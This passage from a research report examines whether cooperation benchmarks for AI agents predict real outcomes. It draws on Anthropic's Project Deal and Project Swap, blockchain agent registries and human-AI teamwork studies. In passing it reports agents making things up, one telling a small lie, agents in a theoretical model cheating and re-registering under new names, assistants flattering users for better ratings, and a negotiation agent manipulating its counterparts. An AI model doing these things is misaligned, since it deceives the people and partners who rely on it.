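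Anthropic's concern is still reasonable. Participants saw four sets of results side by side, whereas a customer normally sees only one and can't know what a better agent would have got. In an economics paper, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on their quality. If customers can't judge quality from their own deals, they will need other evidence, such as a benchmark. But customer satisfaction isn't a very sensitive check on the benchmark, since even two models as different as Opus and Haiku produced no clear gap in satisfaction in Project Deal.

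Many participants liked the service, and 46% said they would pay for something similar. That figure can't be used to compare the models, because everyone had Opus in at least two of the four runs.

### Price advantage and joint surplus

Anthropic's clearest results measure an advantage in bargaining. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same two colleagues as buyer and seller. The joint surplus was the same in both deals, whatever the bicycle was worth to each of them, so the better agent only moved $27 from the buyer to the seller.

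The average price effects also nearly cancel. An Opus seller raised the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowered it by $2.45. If the two effects are additive, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the price by only 23 cents.

A hypothetical deal shows what a measure of joint surplus would add. Suppose a seller would accept $20 for a tent. One buyer would pay up to $50, and another, who is about to go camping, would pay up to $80.

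| Deal | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer, with a strong agent for the seller | $40 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| First buyer, with a strong agent for the buyer | $28 | $8 | $22 | $30 |
| Second buyer | $35 | $15 | $45 | $60 |

The first two deals differ in price by $12 but have the same joint surplus. The third deal creates twice as much value, although the seller gets $5 less than in the first. Researchers who judged the seller's agent by price alone would prefer the first deal.

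One of the real deals shows the same problem. An agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, another agent accepted on behalf of a colleague, and the two colleagues went through with it. Both people presumably gained, but the price was zero.

Joint surplus can't be calculated from Anthropic's interviews, which recorded the lowest prices sellers would accept but not the most buyers would pay for each item. Buyers had described what they wanted before they knew what was for sale. A budget of $100 for any bicycle doesn't show what someone would pay for a ten-year-old folding one that needs repairs. Anthropic could have asked buyers afterwards for the most they would have paid for each item they got, though people may not answer such questions accurately.

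### How close it comes to a test

Project Deal meets two of the five requirements for a proper test, because its outcomes came from outside any benchmark and Anthropic knew which model ran each agent. Its random assignment is also better than anything available in ordinary market records.

But only two models took part, so any score that differs between them correlates perfectly, positively or negatively, with any outcome that differs between them. For example, Opus costs more to use than Haiku, so ranking the two by usage price would have correctly predicted which one made more deals and got better prices.

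The study also didn't include a cooperation score for either model or hold general capability constant. Anthropic picked the two models because one was more capable than the other. Capability is therefore the most obvious explanation for the results, which agree with earlier simulations in which weaker agents got worse prices.

Run A was the only one that led to exchanges, and every agent in it used Opus 4.5, so the real exchanges can't be used to compare models. Runs B and C are a proxy for real exchanges, though a fairly realistic one, because the agents were trading real people's belongings and participants didn't know which run would count. There is no obvious reason the agents would have bargained differently if run B had been the one that counted.

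Like the simulated markets, the proxy runs stop at the agreement, so they can't show whether an item matches its description. This could matter because agents sometimes made things up, and a false claim about a bicycle's brakes, for example, could do harm. While arranging the day with the dog, one agent told a harmless lie, that it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home.

The participants were also unusual. They were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, had $100 each to spend and traded with colleagues they would see again. Anthropic calls them self-selected and says it didn't make the market especially competitive. Firms buying from strangers would have much more to lose, and their agents would often face models from other developers. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, also doubts that the price advantage would carry over to online shops, where there may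 be no price to negotiate.

### A sequel with books

Anthropic published a follow-up, *Project Swap*, in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a better one. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, 201 people took part. Anthropic then re-ran each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions.

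Swapping books without money avoids part of the problem with prices. If two people each prefer the other's book, a swap helps both. But the agents still compete for popular books, so one agent's success can leave someone else worse off.

Anthropic also checked how well the agents understood their principals, which it hadn't measured in the first experiment. Each person and their agent ranked the same ten books, and the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after such a short conversation, but agents still disagreed with their principals on 39% of pairs.

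This check works like a solo baseline, because an agent can rank books without dealing with anyone else. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their principals, not because the agents traded badly. If so, even a perfect measure of cooperation might explain little of how happy people were with their books.

The follow-up also tested instructions more directly, telling half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also try to make sure that everyone got a book. Clubic reports that the ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher. The scale runs from 0 to 1, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* on the Swedish business news site Realtid. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones.

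For testing cooperation, the 0.02 is more interesting than the 0.12, because the instructions changed how the agents treated others without changing the model. But the score measures how well an agent did for its own principal, so it falls if the agent gives up a good book to keep a stranger from ending up with nothing. The number of people who got a book they liked would be a fairer outcome to measure.

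The score also depends on Claude's ranking of the books instead of the participants' own. With only 61% agreement between the two, an agent could improve its score noticeably while making its principal only slightly happier. Realtid reports that the researchers suggest certifying agents and testing whether they have understood their clients.

The sequel supports the finding that the choice of model matters more than the instructions, but the same company ran it, again comparing Opus with Haiku among its own staff. No outside group appears to have repeated either experiment with real goods. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which each agent both buys and sells, arranges to meet the other party and rates the deal afterwards. This covers more of a transaction than Anthropic's price comparison, but the goods are imaginary. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulation, compares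 18 models and finds that they differ in the prices they get but hardly at all in how often they reach a deal.

### What a test would need to add

A future version would need additional models more urgently than additional participants. Researchers could use a dozen or more models from several developers and measure their general and cooperation scores before trading starts. The set could include models with similar general scores but very different cooperation scores.

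The researchers could keep Anthropic's random assignment and re-run the market until each model had represented many of the same people. They would also need to compare total surplus between whole markets. Otherwise, a model could look good by taking the best trading partners and leaving worse ones for the others.

At least one mixed run would have to lead to real exchanges. The researchers could pick it at random after the trading ended, and ask people some weeks later whether they had kept the goods and would use the same agent again. A person can hand over a snowboard only once, so each set of belongings allows only one real run. With 69 people and 12 models, each model would represent about six people in that run and make about 34 purchases and sales for them in total. A reliable comparison would need several such markets, preferably at organisations that don't develop any of the models.

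## Records left by deployed agents

In Project Deal, Anthropic controlled which model represented each person, but the project covered one week in one office. Agents in everyday use make far more transactions, and some of those transactions leave public records. Researchers could test benchmarks against these records without setting up a market, as long as the records show how each deal turned out and which model was involved.

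The largest public records are on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly and anyone can read. The two relevant systems are ERC-8004, which lists agents and stores feedback about them, and x402, which handles small automated payments.

### What ERC-8004 and x402 record

The ERC-8004 standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and an owner, and can link to a file describing the agent and its services. Its reputation registry stores feedback. A reviewer submits a number, up to two tags for what it measures, and optionally a link to a file of evidence. The standard also has a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no live version of that registry by May 2026.

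x402 is named after "402 Payment Required", one of the standard codes a web server can send. When a program requests a paid service, such as a piece of market data, the server replies with its terms. The program repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and an intermediary checks the payment and transfers the money, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. They found 11.64 million x402 payments over 30 days on one blockchain, Base, worth about $639,000 in total, or 5.5 cents each on average.

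Most of the feedback and most of the agent identities were on different blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the feedback, while Base had 10.5% of the identities and 79% of the feedback.

Even the basic counts are uncertain. Xiong and colleagues counted 50,985 identities on Base in May, but Jin and colleagues found only 40,591 in August. The count of feedback records on BNB fell from 29,444 to 11,705 between the two studies, although reviewers can only mark feedback as revoked, not delete it. The two studies must have counted differently. Xiong and colleagues read events directly from the blockchain, whereas Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry interface.

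### Empty and duplicated entries

Most registered identities don't seem to belong to a working agent. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration on Ethereum, BNB and Base up to 13 May 2026 and tried to download each agent's description file. They counted a file as valid if it carried the exact label the standard prescribes, then checked whether it declared any service.

| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
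|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The bottom row may still be too generous, because a declared service doesn't necessarily work.

The early registrations on Ethereum seem to contain even less information. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000, all of which appeared within eight hours of the launch. Of these, 7,856 had no linked file, and Liu could retrieve and read a file for only 72 of the other 2,144.

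Many descriptions are also copies. After removing agents' names and web addresses, Xiong and colleagues had 98,702 usable descriptions but only 14,530 different texts. One text, advertising a trading agent, accounted for 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB. Those agents may still be real, since a platform might give every customer a copy of the same product. But if they all run on the same model, they count as one case in a comparison of models.

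Limiting each owner to one agent would remove only some of the excess. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes two ways registries become inflated: a few addresses each register dozens of agents, or many single-use addresses each register one. A limit per address would not prevent the second.

### Who writes the feedback

To look for fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. They treated reviewers as a coordinated group if their wallets' first money came from the same source, directly or through a chain of other wallets. They then removed these groups' feedback to see what remained.

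| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

These shares could be too high because many unrelated people get their first cryptocurrency from the same large exchange. The paper excludes sources that are programs on the blockchain but doesn't mention excluding exchanges' wallets. The shares could also be too low, since the method could miss someone who funds each fake wallet separately.

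Some of the groups are hard to explain innocently, though. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never did anything afterwards. On BNB, a group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all the feedback there. Even if every other flagged reviewer on BNB were genuine, an average of the scores would mostly reflect those 20 reviewers.

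Automated feedback can be honest. In Liu's data, 645 of the 980 feedback records came from one address, but Liu warns that such concentration doesn't prove bad intent. Common tags included "liveness" and "reachability", which suggest routine checks that a service is running. Such checks don't record a partner's opinion of a deal, so they can't serve as a criterion for cooperation either.

Keeping only the agents that look real doesn't remove the suspect feedback. On Ethereum, 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service had feedback from flagged reviewers. When these agents also had other feedback, removing the flagged records typically lowered their average score by about 16 points.

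Requiring evidence of a transaction would exclude almost all of the feedback. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of it had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Across all three, 853 records declared one or the other, and by the paper's counts only 57 of those came from reviewers who weren't flagged. The declared evidence is also weak, because the registry doesn't check it.

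### Scores that measure different things

Even honest feedback would be hard to average, because reviewers use the same number field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no checks and dollars of revenue. On Base, 732 records tagged "revenues" average about 1,640. Averaging within a single tag doesn't always fix this, since reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for both 5-point and 100-point ratings.

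The number can also be almost any size, so one record can change an agent's average to whatever the reviewer wants. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the value needed to move the average to a target τ is:

value = (n + 1)τ − n·m

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. A single record of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Submitting a record on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* limited scores to 0–100 and accepted feedback only from reviewers the agent had authorised. The version that Xiong and colleagues studied has neither restriction.

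A researcher could use the median instead of the average, which would stop one extreme record from skewing the result. The median wouldn't help where most of the records are fake.

### Starting again under a new name

Feedback can also fail as an outcome measure when every reviewer is honest, because an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this problem in a theoretical model, without data from real agents. In the model, a better and longer record brings an agent more business. Each period, the agent can either serve its clients honestly for a fee or take some of the value entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation or none.

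Cheating is more profitable when an agent can quickly rebuild its business under a new identity. As a simplified example, suppose an agent handles $1,000 of clients' money a month and earns a 5% fee, or $50. If it takes the money, it gains $950 more than it would have earned honestly that month, but it then loses $50 in fees for each month it needs to win back the same amount of business. Ignoring the time value of money, cheating is profitable if that takes less than 19 months. If a new identity attracts enough clients within three months, the agent loses only $150 in fees.

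A good reputation doesn't always make honesty more attractive, because it also gives the agent more to steal. Gatta and colleagues work out when this happens in a special case, where reputation changes very slowly and the agent has put down no deposit. The temptation to cheat then grows with reputation if:

θ(1 − β) > f

Here θ is the share of the entrusted value that the agent can take, β is what a dollar in the next period is worth to it today, and f is the fee as a share of the entrusted value. If the fee is 5% and the agent can take everything, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when β is below 0.95. An agent that puts little value on future money could therefore be most tempted to cheat when its record looks best.

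Forcing an agent that cheats to start from nothing is a stronger punishment than letting it keep part of its old reputation, other things being equal. But it makes the records misleading for a researcher who can't connect the two identities. Suppose 100 agents run on each of two models, and 5 agents on the first model cheat, compared with 30 on the second. If every agent that cheated registers again under a new name, both models have 100 active agents with no cheating on their records. The records under the abandoned names would show the difference, but only if clients had reported the cheating and the researcher knew which model had run each agent.

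An ERC-8004 identity is a token, so its owner can also transfer it to someone else. Liu recorded 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 agents. Many could be routine, such as when a platform registers agents and then passes them to customers. But a transfer can give the new owner feedback that someone else earned, possibly with a different model.

### What payments can show

Payments look like a better outcome than ratings because they involve real money. If one agent keeps buying from another, the buyer is probably satisfied enough to return. The buyers on Base averaged 689 payments each in 30 days, so there is plenty of repeat activity.

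An x402 payment doesn't show that the seller delivered anything, or that the buyer was a language model rather than an ordinary program. A seller could also appear to have regular customers by paying itself from a second wallet. There is usually little bargaining to study, because the seller's server states the terms and the buyer pays or goes elsewhere.

Some outcomes depend on faults in the payment software. Jin and colleagues read problem reports from projects that build such agents, and nine of the reports concerned payments. In one, a service ran after the software had checked a payment but before collecting the money. In another, the server rejected a valid payment. A researcher might mistake the first fault for cheating by the buyer and the second for a deal that fell through.

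It's also hard to connect a payment to a particular agent. Xiong and colleagues found that the link is clear only when the money goes directly to a wallet that just one agent has declared as its own. Often several agents share a wallet, or the money first enters a common account. Of the 669 feedback records on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 pointed to the same account, which belongs to a system called the Agent Commerce Protocol.

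That system may hold the most useful public records for this purpose. It holds a client's money in escrow until the job ends. Its records identify the client, the provider and the job, and show whether the provider was paid or the client got a refund. A researcher could measure how often each provider's jobs succeed and how often clients return, without using ratings. Refunds would need some interpretation, because a difficult job can fail even if both sides cooperate well.

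However, the escrow records are not reliably linked to ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between the wallets providers used for escrow jobs and those agents had declared in the registry.

Much of the other activity has little to do with cooperation. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer tools to other programs. The wallets sent 87,359 successful transactions in seven months. The researchers could identify the purpose of just under half of the transactions, and nearly all of these were transfers of digital tokens, permissions to spend them, or trades on automated exchanges. An agent that trades well on an exchange may be good at predicting prices, but it doesn't need to reach an agreement with anyone.

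### Which model runs the agent

The registry doesn't require owners to state which model their agent uses. The required fields in the published draft include the agent's name, description and contact points. The recommended version number refers to the connection method, so an entry marked "version 0.3.0" doesn't identify the language model.

Owners can name the model in the free-text description or in an extra field, so some entries may include it. But Liu's dataset has no column for the model, and Xiong and colleagues don't include it among the features they checked. Researchers would have to search the files and trust what owners wrote. An owner could claim to use an expensive model while running a cheap one, or switch models without updating the entry.

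Researchers cannot match a benchmark score to these records without knowing which model the agent used. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, its model or software version, what it may do and spend, and evidence of its past behaviour. These details would help researchers as well as trading partners, particularly if the model's supplier confirmed the version.

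### Supplier negotiations and shopping agents

A company that uses its own agents can know which model ran each conversation. If it switches models, it can compare the results before and after or, better, assign the two models at random for a while. It also knows which suppliers or customers it has dealt with before, so a change of account name matters less.

Supplier negotiation is the most obvious place to look. Walmart, one of the companies MIT Sloan names as using AI for supplier deals, ran early trials with Pactum, a maker of negotiation software. People represented the suppliers in those trials, so the results depend partly on whether people are willing to bargain with a machine and can't show how well two agents work together.

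The results that matter most to a buyer can also be poor measures of cooperation. As in Project Deal, a lower price only moves money from one side to the other, and better payment terms for the buyer can reduce the joint surplus. Suppose a buyer owes a supplier $100,000 and its agent negotiates an extra 30 days to pay. If the buyer borrows at 5% a year and the supplier at 12%, the delay saves the buyer about $411 and costs the supplier about $986, leaving the two firms $575 worse off overall.

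An agent that offered to pay 30 days early in return for a $700 discount would leave both firms nearly $290 better off. A company that recorded only the length of its payment terms would rank this agent below the first one. The company would need to know the supplier's borrowing costs to see the difference, and the supplier may not want to reveal them.

A shopping agent that buys from an ordinary online shop at a fixed price has no agent on the other side and nothing to negotiate. The shop can record returns and repeat orders, but these mostly show whether the agent understood its customer and chose a suitable product. These records would be more useful for studying cooperation if the shop also used an agent and the two agents had to agree on a price, a delivery date or what to do about a damaged item.

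### What a marketplace would have to log

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to ERC-8004, including fixed scales for feedback, links to verified transactions, and limits on how much influence one person can have through many accounts. These would make the feedback more trustworthy, but a test of cooperation scores needs more. A marketplace would have to log the following:

| Field | Why a researcher needs it |
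|---|---|
| Exact model and version on both sides, confirmed by the supplier of the model | To match each outcome to a benchmark score |
| Each agent's instructions, tools and spending limits | To separate the model from the software and the principal |
| A lasting code for each principal, kept across accounts | To detect restarts, fake reviewers and people trading with themselves |
| How the two agents were matched, and who else was available | To tell whether some models got easier partners |
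| Every negotiation, including those that failed, with the time of each message | To calculate how often agents reach a deal and correct for differences in speed |
| The worst terms each side would accept, recorded privately beforehand | To calculate the joint surplus |
| One transaction number for the agreement, the payment and the delivery | To check whether each side kept its promises |
| Refunds, disputes and who caused them | To separate broken agreements from software faults |
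| Ratings from both sides on one fixed scale, and whether they dealt with each other again | To find out whether the partners were satisfied |

The marketplace would have to collect some of these during the deal. It can ask people months later whether they were satisfied, but by then an operator may have replaced the model without keeping a record of the old version.

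## Outcomes and ratings from human partners

Experiments with human partners avoid one of the main weaknesses of public agent records, because the researchers know which model each person worked with. They can measure how good the joint work was and ask people whether they would want the same partner again. The two measures don't always agree, so a cooperation score might predict only one of them.

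### Training models on a social test

Theory-of-mind questions test a language model's ability to infer what others know, believe and want. In a typical question, one character puts an object away, another moves it while the first is out of the room, and the model has to say where the first character will look for it. A firm might hope that a model that does well on such questions would also understand a customer's half-explained request.

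Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this by taking four methods meant to improve theory of mind and checking whether they also improved conversations with users:

- a "foresee and reflect" prompt, which tells the model to anticipate the user's needs and likely follow-up questions
- a perspective-taking prompt, which tells it to work out what the user already knows and wants to achieve
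- fine-tuning, or further training, on stories with the correct answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answering questions about such stories correctly

The researchers applied the first three methods to GPT-4o and all four to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They gave the models two story tests, rewritten so that the model was one of the characters. On the first, which had 1,200 questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 49% to 51–52%, and Llama's from 33.5% to 37.5–39%. They didn't report a result for reinforcement learning on this test because the training had used the test's data. On the second test, reinforcement learning raised Llama's score from 60.5% to 80.6%, while at least one of the other methods slightly lowered both models' scores.

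GPT-4o's gains of two or three percentage points are too small to be a good test. Two random samples of 1,200 questions can easily differ by four points by chance, and although using the same questions each time makes the comparison more precise, the gains are still modest. If GPT-4o's conversations didn't improve, that could be because its theory of mind hadn't improved much either. Llama's 20-point gain from reinforcement learning is a better test.

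The interactive part covered nine tasks. Seven had a definite goal and used simulated users instead of people. Five of these involved answering questions in different subjects from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turns multiple-choice questions into conversations, and the other two were writing code and editing documents. The researchers scored the remaining two tasks, mental health counselling and emotional support, on qualities such as listening, empathy and safety.

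None of the methods significantly improved any of those seven tasks. The largest overall gain on the ChatBench questions was a quarter of a percentage point, for GPT-4o, and every version of Llama did slightly worse than the original. The version with the large gain on the story test did no better with users:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Second story test | 60.5% | 80.6% |
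| ChatBench questions | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Counselling score | 7.37 | 7.38 |
| Emotional support score | 7.45 | 7.39 |
| Average rank from real users (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 3.09 | 3.08 |

The prompts did help with counselling and emotional support. Both raised GPT-4o's counselling score from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but statistically significant gain. It isn't clear that theory of mind was responsible, though, because the "foresee and reflect" prompt also told the model to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone". That instruction would probably raise a counselling score even if the model understood the user no better.

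### What the users preferred

For the last row of the table, Gong and colleagues recruited 100 people online and randomly assigned them to the GPT-4o or the Llama versions. Each person chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and had a three-round conversation about it. In each round they ranked replies from all the versions without knowing which was which, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

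The rankings hardly differed from chance. With four versions of GPT-4o, the average rank would be 2.5 if nobody had a preference, and the actual averages ran from 2.43 to 2.56 (p = 0.52). The rankings of the five Llama versions were even closer to chance (p = 0.94). The reinforcement-learning version of Llama came first in 11.3% of rankings, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Given the overall result, this difference may be random, but it doesn't suggest that people appreciated the extra 20 points on the story test.

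Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too subtle for users to notice, or that users wanted different things from the conversation. If they wanted different things, averaging could hide real preferences. The average ranks would come out equal if half the users consistently liked the version that asked questions and the other half liked the one that gave advice. Each user ranked the versions three times, so the researchers could check whether each user kept choosing the same one.

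The procedure also measured preferences for single replies rather than for partners. Each round continued from the favourite reply, so a version often had to respond in a conversation shaped by another, and few people would have talked to the same version throughout. Some benefits of understanding a person, such as remembering what upset them earlier, might appear only over a longer conversation with one model.

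The study also didn't collect both a measured result and a rating for the same conversation. The code and exam questions had objective results but involved no human users. People did take part in the emotional conversations, but their preferences were the only result recorded. The study therefore can't show whether people prefer the partners they do better work with.

The study is good evidence that training a model to pass a static social test doesn't automatically make it a better partner. It is weaker evidence about whether the test can help a firm choose between existing models. Drilling pupils on one exam can raise their marks without making them better at the subject, but the exam may still be a decent way to compare pupils who weren't drilled.

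The two original models allow a very rough comparison of that kind. GPT-4o scored well above Llama on the first story test (49% to 33.5%) and on the ChatBench questions (83.2% to 71.4%). But both scored 7.37 in counselling, and Llama scored slightly higher in emotional support. General capability could explain GPT-4o's lead on the ChatBench questions, and its higher theory-of-mind score didn't come with a higher score in the conversations where understanding people should matter most. Two models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but these results are discouraging for the test.

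### Solo ability and collaborative ability

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked instead at differences between users. They wanted to know whether people who do well alone also do well with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in subjects such as maths, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and others with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B.

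Their method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a person's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. In simplified form, each person has two abilities:

log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − d

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ − d

Here θ is the person's solo ability, κ is their collaborative ability, and d is the question's difficulty. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.) Suppose two people both have a θ of 0 and face a question with a d of 0, so each has a 50% chance alone. If one has a κ of 1.0 and the other 0.4, their chances with AI are 73% and 60%, a difference that a solo test would not measure.

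Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted new answers better than a model with a single ability. The improvement was about five times its standard error. The two abilities still overlap, since people who did well alone also tended to do best with AI, although weaker solo performers gained more from it.

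People with better theory of mind did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. A genuine measure of cooperation should produce this pattern. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* gives examples of the difference. Some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others said they weren't good at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a twelve-year-old.

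Riedl and Weidmann also found that moment-to-moment changes in how well users took the AI's perspective affected the quality of its replies. A measure that changes within a conversation presumably comes from the user's messages. If each person's theory-of-mind score came from the same messages, the predictor and the outcome would share a source, because a user who wrote a clear request would get both a high score and a better answer. The result would then not show that a separate social test predicts the quality of the AI's replies.

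Riedl and Rosas add that access to AI brought no benefit to users whose theory of mind was zero. The estimate is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual in this kind of model, the upper end would raise a 30% chance of a right answer to about 46%. The data are therefore compatible with both no benefit and a fairly large one.

### Help that isn't copying

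A person can get more answers right with AI by copying the AI's answers. In the data that Riedl and Weidmann used, people alone got about 56% of the answers right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama alone got 39%, according to Northeastern University. People who copied every answer from GPT-4o would gain about 15 percentage points on average without any cooperation.

Copying doesn't explain the whole gain, though. Llama was worse than the average person, yet Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people did 23 points better with it than alone, and 29 points better with GPT-4o, after allowing for the difficulty of the questions. Riedl and Rosas also found that people did better with the AI even on questions it couldn't solve by itself. The estimated gain is 0.80 on the log-odds scale, which would raise a 30% chance of answering correctly to about 49%.

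Part of this could come from having a second attempt. Some of the results count people who corrected a wrong solo answer when they had the AI, but people sometimes correct a mistake without help when they think about a question again. A group that got a second attempt without AI would show how often this happens. An AI that fails when asked directly might also succeed when a user explains the question differently, although this is arguably cooperation too.

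Few other studies include the solo results needed to make this distinction. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the comparisons (9%) also reported how the AI performed alone. In those, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation.

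So in a typical experiment, the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better working alone. People also benefited more from the AI when it was stronger on its own than they were, which suggests that general capability already predicts much of what an AI adds. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step of the automated process.

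### Reversing the design

The collaborative ability that Riedl and Weidmann measure is a trait of the person using the AI, so a firm can't use it to choose which AI to buy. The firm could use the measure to decide who should get AI tools or who needs training in using them. The data include only two models, so they offer very little evidence about how models differ.

GPT-4o led Llama by 32 percentage points when the models worked alone, but by only 6 points in how much they helped people. ChatBench, whose set-up looks so similar that the two studies may share data, also found that a model's accuracy when working alone fails to predict its accuracy with a user. A cooperation score could improve the prediction, but the unexplained difference might instead come from users catching a weak model's mistakes.

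The same design could measure the AI's contribution if each model worked with many people and each person worked with several models. The second equation would then become:

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ + c − d

The new term, c, is what a particular model adds, compared with the other models. To estimate it fairly, the researchers would give people the models in random order, with different questions each time and no names attached. They would also test every model alone on the same questions. In an invented example, people alone get 56% right and three models perform as follows:

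| | Right answers alone | Right answers with people |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 74% |
| Model B | 70% | 82% |
| Model C | 85% | 86% |

Model C gives the best joint result, but it does almost as well alone. Models A and B perform equally well alone, but people do much better with B than with A. A cooperation score that measures something besides capability should therefore rank B above A. If it only ranks C first, it adds no information to the solo results, in which C already scores highest.

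A model might also suit some people and not others. One that explains every step could help a beginner and annoy an expert. Riedl and Rosas point out that researchers can't identify this effect with a single AI partner, because they can't tell it apart from the person's general skill with AI. They can identify it with several models, as long as each person does enough tasks with each one to distinguish a good match from luck.

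Researchers may also need newer models to find much variation in c. Riedl and Rosas infer from the pattern of errors that only the humans in the original data adapted to their partners. A model that detected a user's confusion, or asked for the missing question, would give researchers more cooperation to measure.

Another way to isolate the AI's contribution is to control how the person behaves. In the first experiment in *DPMT* (2025), people played a cooking game with a language-model partner and had to follow a fixed strategy. This makes AI partners easier to compare, because a skilled player can't make up for a weak AI partner. But it also removes much of what makes people difficult to work with, such as changing their minds or misunderstanding a message, so it would be sensible to test ordinary play as well.

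As in Project Deal, two models are too few to test a cooperation score, however many people take part. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the risk that item response theory gives distorted results when the set of models is small or unusual. The risk is probably greatest for the more complicated versions, which estimate several abilities at once.

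*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators focus too much on what AI can do alone. If more developers tested their models with people and also published the solo results, they would gradually produce the data for this design.

### A well-liked partner and a good result

Accuracy on exam questions doesn't measure how people felt about their partner, and they can feel very differently about two partners even when the results are similar. The classic example is a 2021 study, from before modern chatbots, in which Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had people play the cooperative card game Hanabi with two AI partners. Players in Hanabi see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints. One AI partner followed rules its programmers had written, and the other had learned by trial and error. The scores didn't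 differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and trusted it more.

The two partners would have looked interchangeable from the scores alone, while someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the rule-based partner played better. A buyer needs both measures, because people may stop using a partner they dislike even if they were doing fine with it.

Newer work with language models hasn't produced an equally clear comparison. *DPMT* used game scores in its first experiment. Its second used a questionnaire with five-point ratings of the partner's playing ability, how smoothly the collaboration went, and how well the partner seemed to understand others' thinking. Separate ratings are a good idea because a single rating of "how good was your partner?" would mix skill at cooking with skill at working together.

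The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues reports results on performance. It excluded papers that measured only people's subjective experience, so it can't fill the gap. Results for trust or satisfaction could be quite different.

### When to believe a rating

The best argument for ratings is that they can capture things test scores miss. A person knows whether the AI ignored their suggestions, made them repeat themselves or left them to tidy up its work. None of this affects accuracy on a ten-question test, but it could determine whether they want to work with the AI for another year. In counselling, the person's experience is also a large part of the purpose.

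For a firm, the most useful of these ratings may be whether a partner would work with its agent again, because a customer or supplier who refuses to deal with the agent can't produce any joint surplus with it. Repeat business would be better evidence than a stated intention, but it takes months to observe, and people sometimes return only because they have no alternative.

People also give higher ratings to assistants that are pleasant. Someone may give a polite assistant a high score out of courtesy. Flattery is more harmful because it can raise the rating while making the result worse. If a manager has underestimated the cost of a project, an assistant that praises the plan may get a better rating than one that finds the mistake.

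Something similar happened in the negotiation competition, where the "Therapist 2.0" agent left its counterparts satisfied while trying to get as much as possible out of them. Those counterparts were AI agents, so people might react differently, but a cooperation benchmark validated only against partner ratings could favour such an agent.

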